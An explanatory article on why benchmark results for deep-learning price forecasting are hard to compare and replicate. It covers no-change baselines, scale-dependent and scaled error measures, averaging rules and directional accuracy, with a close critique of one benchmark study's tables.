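# Deep learning for financial time-series forecasting: why benchmark results on price data are hard to compare and replicate

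## What does a price-forecasting benchmark measure, and how is a score produced?

Financial time-series forecasting estimates future market prices, such as tomorrow's closing price of a share or the dollar value of the euro four hours from now, from a time series of past observations made at equal intervals. Over the past decade, much of the research has moved to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. *Financial Time Series Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Sezer, Gudelek and Ozbayoglu, 2019) reviewed work from 2005 to 2019 and concluded that deep models beat older machine-learning methods in the vast majority of studies. The literature has grown quickly since. *Deep learning models for price forecasting of financial time series* (Zhang, Sjarif and Ibrahim, 2023) searched for papers from 2020 to 2022, found 711 records and kept 72. Of the roughly 230 papers read in full,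 it excluded 60 because samples, results or details of the method were missing.

A benchmark is a fixed set of data, rules and error measures that researchers use to rank models. It measures how close each model's forecasts came to the prices that followed, for particular assets over a particular period. It does not measure profit, which also depends on trading costs and on how much a trader buys.

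### Prices and returns

A price is a level, and a return is the proportional change in that level from one time step to the next. If Bitcoin moves from 100,000 to 100,783 dollars in an hour, the return is 0.783 percent. Researchers often use the logarithm of the ratio of the two prices instead, which is nearly the same for small moves and can be added over successive hours.

Prices an hour apart are very strongly correlated because the price usually changes little in an hour, but one hour's return is almost no guide to the next. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) reports the correlation between consecutive hourly returns for twelve assets, which ranges from −0.002 for the dollar against the yen to −0.085 for the cryptocurrency ADA. The square of this correlation is the share of variance in returns that a linear forecast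 from the previous return could explain, about 0.7 percent for ADA and 0.01 percent for the euro against the dollar.

Economists usually explain this with the efficient market hypothesis, which Eugene Fama set out in 1970. If prices already reflect the available information, only news moves them, and nobody can foresee news. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argue that a stable pattern will disappear once enough investors discover it and trade on it. The hypothesis has limits that depend on the time scale. When Fama shared the 2013 economics prize with Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013) summarized their findings as showing that nobody can predict stock and bond prices over days or weeks, but that their broad course over three to five years is partly foreseeable.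 Deep-learning benchmarks mostly cover the shorter time scales, with steps of minutes, hours or days.

Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, fitted a fixed set of baseline models to hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks and explained at most 0.44 percent of the variance. Across 97 configurations of a public collection of general forecasting data, the same procedure explained a median of 56 percent. A richer model might find more in the stock returns, so 0.44 percent is a lower bound on their predictability. Still, the difficulty seems to come more from the target than from the networks. When Wan and colleagues trained one small network on the same stocks with the same squared-error objective, its forecasts correlated at 0.53 with changes in trading volume and at 0.046 with returns.

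### The no-change forecast

The simplest model of such a price is the random walk, in which the next price equals the current one plus an unpredictable shock:

y(t+1) = y(t) + e(t+1)

If the shocks average zero and nothing known at time t helps to predict them, then the expected price at every later step is today's price. The best forecast h steps ahead is therefore

ŷ(t+h) = y(t)

The no-change forecast, also called the naive, persistence or random-walk forecast, predicts a return of zero. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that any method that appears to beat it on a true random walk has done so by luck.

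Real prices also drift a little, but over four hours or a day the drift hardly matters. Bitcoin's hourly returns in Saidd's data average about 0.004 percent, around one two-hundredth of their standard deviation of 0.783 percent. Drift grows in proportion to time, while the random part grows with the square root of time, so on these figures the two would be equal after about four years.

Long before deep learning, economists knew that the no-change forecast, which uses today's price as the prediction, was hard to beat. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) traces this finding to Meese and Rogoff, who showed in 1983 that a random walk beat economic models of exchange rates at horizons of one to twelve months, even when they gave those models the true future values of their explanatory variables. For the stock market, the survey *Forecasting* (2020) reports that the no-change forecast beats the great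 majority of professional forecasters.

The no-change forecast also looks accurate on a chart. Plotted one step ahead, it is the price curve shifted slightly to the right, so it stays close to the real curve throughout. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that the eye judges the small horizontal gap between the curves, while the error is the vertical gap. Correlation is misleading in the same way. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested pretrained forecasting models on two US stock-index futures and found a correlation above 0.9996 between forecast and actual price level for every model, but the correlation for the no-change forecast was even higher. A price chart on which the two lines nearly coincide is therefore not evidence of skill, though papers still present such charts as if they were.

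### The competing models

Recurrent networks process a series one step at a time and keep a compressed summary of earlier steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, was the usual choice for years. Convolutional networks slide learned filters along the series. ModernTCN uses unusually long filters, while TimesNet first rearranges the series into a grid based on its strongest cycles.

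Transformers rely on attention, a mechanism that weighs each part of the input against the others. PatchTST cuts the price history into short patches and applies attention between them. iTransformer applies attention between variables, such as price and volume, instead of between time steps. Autoformer searches for repeating cycles, and TimeXer handles the series to be forecast separately from the supporting series.

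The linear models began as a challenge to the Transformers. DLinear splits the history into a trend and a remainder and applies a weighted sum to each. In Saidd's four-hour set-up, it has about 1,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 438,000 for Autoformer. N-HiTS, a stack of fully connected layers that work at several time resolutions, is usually grouped with the linear models.

The newest family is time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series from many fields and then applied to a new series with little or no further training. Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex are current examples. Kronos is a specialized model trained on more than 12 billion records of market prices.

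### One score, from raw data to table entry

Saidd's study uses 918 training runs to compare the nine models above that are not pretrained. It reports, for example, that ModernTCN's error on Bitcoin at a four-hour horizon is 731.63 tether (a digital token that tracks the dollar). That figure depends on about a dozen decisions, and another careful researcher could have made nearly all of them differently.

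Saidd used hourly data for four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four stock indices. The data give the opening, highest, lowest and closing price and the trading volume for each hour. Saidd kept the most recent 30,000 hours of each series, up to February 2026. That is about three and a half years for Bitcoin, which trades around the clock, but nearly five years for currency pairs, which don't trade at weekends. Two assets in the same table can therefore cover different periods. Data differ more between studies. Zhang and colleagues found that most papers used daily data and that Yahoo Finance was the most common source. Even "the closing price" is ambiguous, because some series adjust it for dividends and share splits.

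Saidd then split the data in strict chronological order. The oldest 70 percent went to training, the next 15 percent to a validation set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and the last 15 percent to a test set, on which the score depends. For Bitcoin, the test set is a single stretch of 4,500 hours, or about 188 days. Saidd trained each network once and then moved its input forward through the test period without retraining. Other researchers retrain as time advances or score several separate periods, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that the field has no settled standard for choosing among these designs.

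Normalisation rescales the data before training, because networks learn poorly from inputs that differ in size by orders of magnitude. Saidd subtracted the mean of the training data and divided by its standard deviation. If those were 40,000 and 15,000 dollars (invented figures), a price of 70,000 would enter the network as 2.0. Saidd converted the forecasts back to prices before computing errors. Without that conversion, errors are measured in standard deviations, and with the invented figures the same forecasts would score about 0.05 instead of 731.63. Computing the mean over the whole series, including the test period, causes leakage because it lets information from the future into the inputs. Smoothing a series before splitting it has the same effect.

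The look-back window is the stretch of past observations a model receives, and the horizon is how many steps ahead it forecasts. The Bitcoin score comes from a look-back window of 24 hours and a horizon of 4 hours. For the 24-hour horizon, Saidd used 96 hours of history. Because both the horizon and the amount of input change, comparing the two settings mixes the effects of both, although Saidd presents them as differing only in difficulty. In both settings, each model forecasts the closing prices for every hour of the horizon at once. Some other studies forecast a single step, feed that forecast back in as input and repeat, which lets errors build up.

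Such a procedure is hard to describe completely. For example, Saidd's text describes keeping 30,000 hours and then cutting them into windows, but its data table lists 30,000 windows. Cutting 30,000 hours into 28-hour windows (24 in, 4 out) yields 29,973 windows, and the longer setting yields 29,881. The difference is unlikely to change any ranking, but it would be enough to stop a second researcher from matching the last digits of the results.

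Scores also depend on hyperparameters, settings such as network size or learning rate that the researcher must fix before training. Saidd gave each model five trials per asset class and horizon, 270 in total. The trials used one representative asset for each class (Bitcoin, the euro against the dollar, and the Dow Jones index), and the setting with the lowest validation error was applied to the whole class. Many papers put more effort into tuning their own model than its rivals, so giving every model the same number of trials is an improvement. But the listed options for Autoformer alone combine into 160 variants, before counting batch size and learning rate, and five trials can test very few of them. Saidd acknowledges that this may disadvantage models with larger search spaces and that the middle of the ranking might shift with more trials.

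With the settings fixed, Saidd trained each model on each asset and horizon three times, once with each of three seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Nine models, twelve assets, two horizons and three seeds make 648 final training runs, and the 270 trials bring the total to 918. Many published comparisons use only one seed.

Each run yields forecasts for the test period, which the error measure condenses into one number. The two commonest measures are root mean squared error (RMSE) and mean absolute error (MAE):

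RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Here yᵢ is an actual price, ŷᵢ its forecast and n the number of forecasts. RMSE squares the errors before averaging, so it gives large errors more weight than MAE does, and the choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. A model with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 dollars has an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 2.65. A second model that is off by 2.2 dollars every time scores 2.2 on both, so it ranks below the first on MAE but above it on RMSE. In Saidd's results the two measures rank the models almost identically.

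The training objective also affects a model's score. Saidd trained all nine models to minimise squared error, which suits a ranking by RMSE. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare models by MAE after training the proposed model on absolute error and every competitor on squared error, which favours the proposed model. Some studies, including Saidd's, also report directional accuracy, the share of cases in which a model correctly predicts the sign of a price change.

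RMSE and MAE are both in the units of the price, so errors for Bitcoin and the euro have no common scale. Saidd therefore ranks the models. He first averages the errors from the three seeds into one number for each model, asset and horizon (731.63 is one of these averages). He then ranks the nine models from 1 to 9 in each of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon. The headline table gives each model's average rank.

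| Model | Family | Mean rank | Lowest RMSE (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | Convolutional | 1.333 | 18 |
| PatchTST | Transformer | 2.000 | 3 |
| iTransformer | Transformer | 3.667 | 0 |
| TimeXer | Transformer | 4.292 | 0 |
| DLinear | Linear | 4.958 | 0 |
| N-HiTS | Fully connected | 5.250 | 3 |
| TimesNet | Convolutional | 7.708 | 0 |
| Autoformer | Transformer | 7.833 | 0 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 7.958 | 0 |

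ModernTCN ranks first and PatchTST second. ModernTCN's lead is widest outside the cryptocurrencies, where it has the lowest error in 15 of 16 cases in Saidd's asset-by-asset table. The text gives the count as 16, but in the table PatchTST has the lowest error on the pound against the dollar at four hours. Among the cryptocurrencies, ModernTCN has the lowest error in only three of eight cases.

Ranks solve the problem of units by discarding the size of the differences. On Bitcoin at four hours, PatchTST scored 731.05 and ranked one place ahead of ModernTCN, which scored 731.63, a difference of 0.08 percent. In the same column, Autoformer scored 1,284.90 and ranked only one place ahead of the LSTM, which scored 8,029.90. Adding or removing a model can also change the average ranks, because each rank depends on which other models are included. The table leaves out the no-change forecast, so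 it ranks the nine networks against each other but doesn't show whether any of them beats that forecast.

Saidd attributes the LSTM's enormous errors in the bottom row to convergence failures, meaning that training never settled on a good solution, yet also concludes that recurrent networks are uncompetitive for this kind of forecasting. One network's failure to train under a budget of five trials is weak evidence about the whole family.

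### Reproducing, replicating and comparing

People who ask whether a result like this one "holds up" may mean any of three things.

Reproducing a result means getting the same numbers from the same data and code, so it depends on what is released with the paper. Saidd promises the complete pipeline in the introduction, including raw data and trained models, but the reproducibility statement at the end of the paper describes a narrower release. It contains the errors of every run, the frozen settings and the statistical results, but not the full training code or the logs of the tuning trials. An outsider can therefore recompute the mean ranks from the individual errors but cannot repeat the 918 training runs from that release alone. Upadhyay's audit likewise includes a script that rebuilds every reported number from the saved forecasts. Even with all the code, a retrained network's results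 may differ in the last digits, because different types of graphics processors round differently.

Replicating a result means reaching the same finding with new runs, code or data. For example, a researcher could download hourly Bitcoin prices from another exchange, reimplement ModernTCN, train it with new seeds and check whether it still beats PatchTST. None of the numbers would match, but the replication would succeed if ModernTCN still won. Replication is sometimes possible even when a result can't be reproduced for free. *Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios* (2026) omits its raw inputs because they are under licence, but it specifies the design in full, so a team that paid for the data could repeat the study.

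Comparing results means setting two published numbers side by side without running anything. It takes the least work of the three and is by far the most common, but it also requires the most agreement beforehand, because both papers must use the same asset, test period, horizon, error units, measure and averaging method. If a second paper reported an RMSE of 600 for its own network on Bitcoin, the figure could be lower than 731.63 because the network was better, because Bitcoin was cheaper or less volatile in the test period, or because the horizon was one hour instead of four.

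## Why can raw error figures not be compared across assets or papers?

An RMSE or MAE in price units grows with the price of the asset and with how much that price moves, whatever the skill of the model. The no-change forecast gives a sense of how large the effect is. If the price is P and the standard deviation of the hourly return is σ, the price an hour from now will typically differ from the current one by about P × σ, so

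RMSE of the no-change forecast, one hour ahead ≈ P × σ

In Saidd's data, σ is 0.783 percent for Bitcoin and 0.109 percent for the euro against the dollar. At round prices of 100,000 and 1.15 dollars, the no-change forecast has an RMSE of about 783 dollars on Bitcoin and 0.00125 dollars on the euro. A model that removed 1 percent of the error in both markets would have RMSEs of about 775 and 0.00124 dollars. It would be equally skilled in both, but its Bitcoin RMSE would be about 625,000 times its euro RMSE. The difference in price accounts for a factor of about 87,000 and the difference in volatility for a factor of about 7. ModernTCN's actual errors at four hours, 731.6 and 0.00152, differ by a factor of about 480,000, and a reader cannot tell from that ratio which market it forecasts better.

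An asset's price, and therefore its raw error, depends partly on convention. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that converting a series into another currency changes its error. At 150 yen to the dollar, ModernTCN's Bitcoin error becomes about 110,000 in yen. Similarly, splitting each of a company's shares into ten divides the RMSE of every forecast of its share price by ten.

Raw errors for a single asset also depend on the test period. The S&P 500 stood at roughly 2,000 points in 2015 and roughly 6,000 in 2025. With a daily volatility of 1 percent in both years, the no-change forecast would have had a one-day RMSE of about 20 points in 2015 and 60 in 2025. A 2025 model with an RMSE of 55 would then be 8 percent better than no change, while a 2015 model with an RMSE of 20 would be no better, even though its RMSE would be little more than a third as large. If volatility had been 2 percent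 in 2025, the no-change RMSE would have been about 120 points. RMSE and MAE work well for comparing several models on one asset, over one test period and at one horizon, because the price level and volatility are then the same for all of them.

### What goes into a category average

Averaging over assets makes the scale problem harder to see. Saidd reports a mean RMSE for each asset class, taken over four assets and two horizons. ModernTCN's mean for cryptocurrencies is 314.66, so its eight errors total 2,517.3. Bitcoin's two errors, 731.6 at 4 hours and 1,617.4 at 24 hours, make up 93 percent of that total. The other six errors, for Ether, BNB and ADA, average 28.0.

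The same subtraction works for all nine models:

| Model | Published crypto mean RMSE | Bitcoin only (2 cases) | Other three coins (6 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 314.66 | 1,174.5 | 28.0 |
| PatchTST | 314.87 | 1,175.1 | 28.1 |
| TimeXer | 318.38 | 1,187.6 | 28.6 |
| iTransformer | 320.83 | 1,197.4 | 28.6 |
| DLinear | 323.48 | 1,208.1 | 28.6 |
| N-HiTS | 352.91 | 1,327.5 | 28.0 |
| TimesNet | 352.92 | 1,317.0 | 31.6 |
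| Autoformer | 532.21 | 1,977.5 | 50.5 |
| LSTM | 2,398.94 | 9,454.3 | 47.2 |

N-HiTS has a published average error 12 percent higher than ModernTCN's, and Saidd puts N-HiTS in the lower-performing group for cryptocurrencies. The whole gap comes from Bitcoin, and the two models are level on the other three coins. In Saidd's asset-by-asset results, N-HiTS has the lowest error on Ether at both horizons and on ADA at four hours. N-HiTS and TimesNet have almost the same published average, but TimesNet's error on the other coins is about 12 percent higher. The LSTM's error is 7.6 times ModernTCN's in the published column but 1.7 times in the last one, where the LSTM also beats Autoformer. Ether's error still makes up most of the last column's average because Ether trades in the thousands of dollars, while ADA trades at around a dollar or less and hardly affects it.

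The foreign exchange average is the most misleading. The LSTM's mean RMSE is 3.668 and ModernTCN's is 0.1098, which makes the LSTM look 33 times worse. On the euro against the dollar, however, the LSTM's error is only about 18 percent higher than ModernTCN's at four hours (0.00179 against 0.00152) and 8 percent higher at 24 hours. The LSTM ranks seventh of nine models on that pair, ahead of Autoformer and TimesNet, whose four-hour errors are nearly twice ModernTCN's.

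So one of the other pairs must drive the average, almost certainly the dollar against the yen. This is an inference, because Saidd shows that pair's errors only in charts. The LSTM's eight foreign-exchange errors add up to about 29. The euro, the pound and the Australian dollar all trade below 1.50 US dollars, so an error of several units on any of them would be several times the price itself. The yen pair trades at around 150, so an error of several yen is a few percent of the price. The LSTM therefore seems to have failed badly on one currency pair and moderately on at least one other. In his closing advice, Saidd says the LSTM ranks last in all conditions, with errors 7 to 33 times higher than the best model's, but this doesn't fit his own euro results.

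Scale affects summary statistics too. In his abstract, Saidd attributes 99.90 percent of the variance in raw errors to the choice of architecture. When he rescales the errors within each combination of asset and horizon, the share falls to 48.32 percent. He says the higher figure is largely due to the LSTM's outlying errors.

The M-competition, published in 1982, tested many forecasting methods on 1,001 economic and business series. Zellner later argued that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, report that Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the series had dominated the RMSE ranking. Armstrong and Collopy also split 191 of the competition's annual and quarterly series into subsamples, ranked 11 to 13 methods on each, and checked how well the rankings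 agreed. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.20 for RMSE, 0.50 for percentage errors and 0.70 for a count of how often a method beat the no-change forecast. They calculated that RMSE would need 170 series to rank methods as reliably as the count did with 18. Those series are very different from hourly prices, so the exact numbers won't carry over, but one expensive asset could dominate the RMSE even more easily in a benchmark with twelve assets.

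### Percentage errors and correlations

The obvious remedy is to divide each error by the price. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) does this:

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / |yᵢ|

This removes P but leaves σ. A one-hour MAPE of 0.3 percent would be very good for Bitcoin but several times worse than the no-change forecast for the euro. MAPE also favors low forecasts, because a forecast of a positive price can be at most 100 percent too low but any amount too high. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, repeat an example in which the true values are spread evenly between 10 and 50. The natural central forecast is 30, but a forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE. The bias is tiny for prices that move by a percent or less.

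MAPE is unreliable for returns. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, use the monthly returns of Walt Disney shares, which include exact zeros, to show that percentage measures can become infinite or undefined. When returns are close to zero, negligible misses produce very large percentage errors. If the actual return is 0.01 percent and the forecast was 0.05 percent, the percentage error is 400 percent.

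Some papers use the symmetric version, sMAPE, which divides by the average size of the actual value and the forecast:

sMAPE = (100/n) Σ 2|yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / (|yᵢ| + |ŷᵢ|)

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) explains that sMAPE lies between 0 and 200 percent and recommends it for comparing series of different magnitudes. For returns, however, sMAPE is misleading. A forecast of zero gives a numerator of |yᵢ| and a denominator of |yᵢ|/2, so it scores 200 percent at every step where the price moves. A forecast with the wrong sign also scores 200 percent, and a forecast with the right sign scores less. Any model that sometimes guesses the sign correctly will therefore score better than the no-change forecast, even if it guesses at random.

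Correlation between forecast and actual price is free of units as well, and it is nearly useless on price levels. Let V be the variance of the price level over the test period and s² the variance of the change over one step. For the no-change forecast, the correlation is approximately

1 / √(1 + s²/V)

Over a few months the price level varies much more than the price moves in an hour. If the level has a standard deviation of 15,000 dollars and the hourly change one of 783, then s²/V is 0.0027 and the correlation is 0.9986. This figure has nothing to do with forecasting skill, because any forecast that stays near the last price will get a similar one. Upadhyay's tests on index futures found correlations this high in practice. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so adding 10,000 dollars to every forecast leaves it unchanged. Hewamalage and colleagues give an example in which a heavily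 biased model ranks ahead for this reason.

One way to make correlation more useful is to compute it within each forecast window, so that the price level no longer matters. *FinTSBridge* (2025), a benchmark built on stock indices, options and Bitcoin, does this with a measure called msIC. For each window, msIC takes the rank correlation between the forecast and actual paths over the steps of the horizon, then averages over windows and variables. The no-change forecast has a flat path and scores about zero, even where its squared error is competitive. *FinTSBridge* concludes that low error alone does not indicate a useful trading signal. That's fair, but msIC also has weaknesses. It ignores the size of the predicted move, so a path that rises by 0.001 percent can score the same as one that rises by 10 percent. In a market that drifts upwards, a forecast that always rises will also score above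 zero without any information about the particular window.

### Dividing by the error of the no-change forecast

A better denominator is the error of the no-change forecast itself, over the same test period and at the same horizon. Theil's U, in the version known as U2, does this with RMSE:

U = RMSE of the model / RMSE of the no-change forecast

Price and volatility both cancel in this ratio, so the model that removed 1 percent of the error in both markets scores 0.99 on both Bitcoin and the euro. A value of 1 means the model is no better than the no-change forecast, and a value above 1 means it is worse. The same ratio computed with MAE is called relative MAE. Readers should check which U a paper means, because an older coefficient, U1, divides the RMSE by the combined size of the actual and forecast values. On Bitcoin at 100,000 dollars, the no-change forecast would get a U1 of about 0.004,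 which looks excellent only because prices are large compared with their hourly changes.

Finance researchers more often report the out-of-sample R², which John Campbell and Samuel Thompson popularised in 2008 for forecasts of the US stock market:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − bᵢ)²

where bᵢ is the benchmark forecast. If the benchmark is no change, this is simply 1 − U², so a U of 0.99 becomes an R² of about 2 percent. Campbell and Thompson used the historical average return as the benchmark. For hourly data the choice hardly matters, because the average return is so close to zero. For single stocks over months it can, since the past average of one volatile stock is often a worse forecast than zero, and a weak benchmark makes every model look better.

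The worst baseline for R² is the average price over the test period. Statistical software often uses it by default, and on price levels it makes R² misleadingly high, as happens with correlation. With the figures above, the no-change forecast would get an R² of 1 − (783/15,000)², or 0.997. If two papers report R² values of 0.997 and 0.003 for the same asset, the second may describe the better model.

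MASE, which Hyndman and Koehler proposed as the standard measure for comparing accuracy across series, takes its denominator from the training data instead:

MASE = [ (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| ] / [ (1/(T−1)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| ]

The numerator is the model's ordinary MAE on the test set. The denominator is the average absolute one-step change over the T training observations, which is the MAE of the no-change forecast on that data. It is zero only if the training series never moves, so MASE avoids the infinite values that percentage errors can produce. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that MASE fits the standard Diebold–Mariano test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, while several rival measures don't.

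A MASE below 1 reliably shows that a model beat the no-change forecast only if the price moved as much in the training period as in the test period. The usual reading, which *Generalisation Bounds* also gives, leaves out this condition. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) notes that two series with identical forecasts and identical test values will have different MASEs if their histories differ. The distortion is large for an asset whose price has grown a lot. Suppose Bitcoin averaged 40,000 dollars in training and 100,000 in the test period, with the same volatility in percent. The no-change forecast would then have a MASE of 2.5, and a model with a MASE of 2.4 would beat it despite scoring well above 1. If the market calms down instead, the no-change forecast's MASE drops below 1, so a model can score below 1 and still be worse than the no-change forecast.

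MASE also depends on the forecast horizon. Its denominator is a one-step error, so Hewamalage and colleagues warn that forecasts many steps ahead will often have a MASE far above 1 because forecasting one step ahead is easier. They add that MASEs from two datasets with different horizons aren't comparable.

A less obvious problem arises when a paper computes MASE on returns. The denominator is then the average absolute difference between consecutive returns, which is the error from forecasting that each return will repeat the last. If returns are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, this poor forecast has an average error √2 times the average absolute return, so predicting zero every time gives a MASE of about 0.71. A paper could therefore report an improvement of nearly 30 percent over "the naive forecast" with a model that has learned nothing.

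Dividing the model's error by the no-change forecast's error at each time step, instead of dividing the totals, is also risky. In Armstrong and Collopy's example, the model forecasts 120, the no-change forecast is 105 and the actual value is 115, so the ratio is 5/10, or 0.5. If the actual value had been 105, the ratio would have been infinite. They replaced ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 10 with 10. In hourly price data, where many changes are close to zero, Theil's U and relative MAE are safer because they sum the errors before dividing.

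### How the averaging rule can pick the winner

Even a good measure for one asset leaves the question of how to combine several. In this invented example, two models forecast Bitcoin and the euro over the same test period:

| Forecast | Bitcoin RMSE | Euro RMSE | Mean raw RMSE | Mean Theil's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 800 | 0.00120 | 400.0 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 760 | 0.00150 | 380.0 | 1.10 |
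| Model B | 808 | 0.00114 | 404.0 | 0.98 |

Model A has the lowest mean raw error, by 6 percent, and model B does worse than the no-change forecast. Model B has the lowest mean Theil's U, and is the only one of the two models to beat the no-change forecast on that measure. Model A's error on the euro is 25 percent above that of the no-change forecast, but this barely affects the raw average. All three forecasts tie with an average rank of 2, because model A comes first on Bitcoin and last on the euro, model B does the opposite, and the no-change forecast comes second on both.

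Averaging raw errors is sometimes reasonable. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a company forecasting sales may well care most about its biggest products, so it makes sense for those to dominate the average. Prices are different because the unit is arbitrary. The mean of 760 and 0.00150 would matter to someone who held exactly one bitcoin and one euro. An investor with equal amounts of money in each would look at percentage errors, and one who wanted to know whether a network can forecast at all would look at the ratio of its error to that of a no-change forecast.

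Ratios need their own averaging rule. Davydenko and Fildes take a method whose MAE is half the benchmark's on one series and double it on another. The two results should cancel, but the ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so the benchmark appears to win. If the two methods swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 0.5 and the average is again 1.25, so each method looks worse than the other depending on which one is the benchmark. The geometric mean solves this:

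mean ratio = exp[ (1/m) Σ ln rⱼ ]

where rⱼ is the ratio on series j and m the number of series. Here it equals 1 either way. In the two-asset example it doesn't change the outcome (model A gets 1.09 and model B still 0.98), but with larger differences between assets it can.

Davydenko and Fildes also show on real data that the choice of standard error measure can reverse the conclusion about the same forecasts. Using 412 product series from a consumer-goods manufacturer, they tested whether experts' manual adjustments improved a software system's forecasts. The adjustments made the forecasts worse by MAPE, which rose from 47.9 to 56.9 percent. But the median percentage error fell from 25.0 to 20.0 percent, and the geometric mean of the relative MAEs was 0.90, a 10 percent improvement.

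Saidd's main table uses averaged ranks, which can mislead however many assets are sampled. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model that is marginally better than its rivals on every series except one, where it is drastically worse. Average rank would still put it first. Ranks also don't show how close two models are, as with ModernTCN and PatchTST, whose average errors differ by less than 1 percent in every asset class.

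For every model except the LSTM, Saidd also plots the RMSE divided by the lowest RMSE for the same asset and horizon. This relative error removes the units but keeps the size of the differences. The same division applied to his tables gives the LSTM a relative error at four hours of 11.0 on Bitcoin, 11.2 on the Dow Jones index and 1.18 on the euro, which describes its failure far better than "33 times worse" does. However, the reference point is the best model in that particular study, which would get 1.0 even if all nine networks did worse than the no-change forecast. Relative errors from different papers therefore can't be compared, whereas a Theil's U against no change at least has the same reference point in each paper.

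### Squared error, absolute error and the best possible forecast

The best forecast under RMSE can also differ from the best forecast under MAE, even for someone who knows the exact probabilities. The mean of the possible outcomes minimizes the average squared error, while the median minimizes the average absolute error.

For a symmetric distribution the two coincide. Market returns are often lopsided, with many small gains and a few large losses. Suppose an index rises by 0.1 percent in nine hours out of ten and falls by 1.4 percent in the tenth. The median return is +0.1 percent and the mean is −0.05 percent. Three constant forecasts then score as follows:

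| Forecast return | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10% (median) | 0.150 | 0.474 |
| 0 (no change) | 0.230 | 0.453 |
| −0.05% (mean) | 0.270 | 0.450 |

The forecasts' ranking on MAE is the reverse of their ranking on RMSE, and the best forecast on MAE predicts a move in the opposite direction from the best on RMSE. The example exaggerates the asymmetry, but in Saidd's data the hourly returns of the German DAX index and of the pound against the dollar are clearly skewed towards large losses.

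Researchers disagree about whether a model must be trained on the measure used to score it. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Kolassa argues that one forecast can't serve several measures, so a researcher who wants to report MAE should submit a separate forecast trained for it. Koutsandreas and colleagues found that with large samples most measures agree on the best method, and that training on one measure and scoring on another makes little difference. Both can be right, depending on how far apart the models are. A model that is 20 percent better than another will usually score better on any sensible measure. But price forecasts often differ by less than 1 percent, and the gap between a mean forecast and a median forecast may then be as large as the gap between models.

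### Two definitions of directional accuracy

Directional accuracy avoids units altogether, since it counts correct signs, but papers define the sign in different ways. One definition measures the change from the last observed price:

sign(ŷ(t+h) − y(t)) = sign(y(t+h) − y(t))

This asks whether the price will be higher or lower than it is now, which is what a trader needs to know. Saidd's formula compares successive forecasts with successive prices:

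sign(ŷᵢ − ŷᵢ₋₁) = sign(yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the last price is 100, the next four prices are 101, 102, 103 and 104, and a model forecasts 104, 103, 102 and 101. All four forecasts and all four prices are above 100, so the model scores 100 percent by the first formula. Between successive hours, the forecasts fall while the prices rise, so by Saidd's formula it gets none of the three changes right. Forecasts of 96, 97, 98 and 99 would score 0 percent on the first formula and 100 percent on Saidd's. Saidd's formula also doesn't specify what comes before the first hour of a window. His text describes the result as the share of correct signs for the next price change, which a reader could easily take for the first definition. His models' scores of around 50 percent therefore can't be compared with figures from a paper that measures from the last price.

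The no-change forecast is awkward under both definitions. If direction is measured from the last price, the forecast has no direction and is right only when the price doesn't change, so researchers have to decide how to count it. If direction is instead measured between one-step forecasts made at successive hours, the no-change forecast gets a direction by accident, because the difference between two neighbouring forecasts is the previous price change. Its score is then how often the price keeps moving in the same direction.

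Fifty percent is not always the right baseline for directional accuracy. If an index rises on 53 percent of the days in the test period, a model that predicts "up" every day scores 53 percent. Directional accuracy also ignores the size of moves, so a model that is right on 55 small moves and wrong on 45 large ones scores 55 percent but may still lose money for anyone who trades on it.

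## Do deep models beat a forecast of no change?

Recent studies that include a no-change forecast mostly find that deep models don't beat it on stock indices or single stocks. The models do beat simple forecasts on some other financial series, and some can rank stocks well enough to make a profit in simulated trading. Many published comparisons leave out the no-change forecast, so their tables can't show whether any of the models beats it.

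### What a table without the no-change forecast leaves open

Saidd reports an RMSE of 731.63 for ModernTCN on Bitcoin at a four-hour horizon. On a random walk, the expected squared error of the no-change forecast grows in proportion to the number of steps ahead. Its average over hours one to four is 2.5 times the one-hour value, so the no-change RMSE is √2.5, or about 1.58, times the price times the hourly volatility.

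If Bitcoin averaged 100,000 dollars in the test period, the no-change forecast would have had an RMSE of about 791 at an hourly volatility of 0.50 percent, and about 680 at 0.43 percent. ModernTCN's RMSE would be 7 percent lower than the first figure and 8 percent higher than the second. Saidd gives the volatility only for the whole sample, so a reader can't tell which value is closer to the volatility in the test period.

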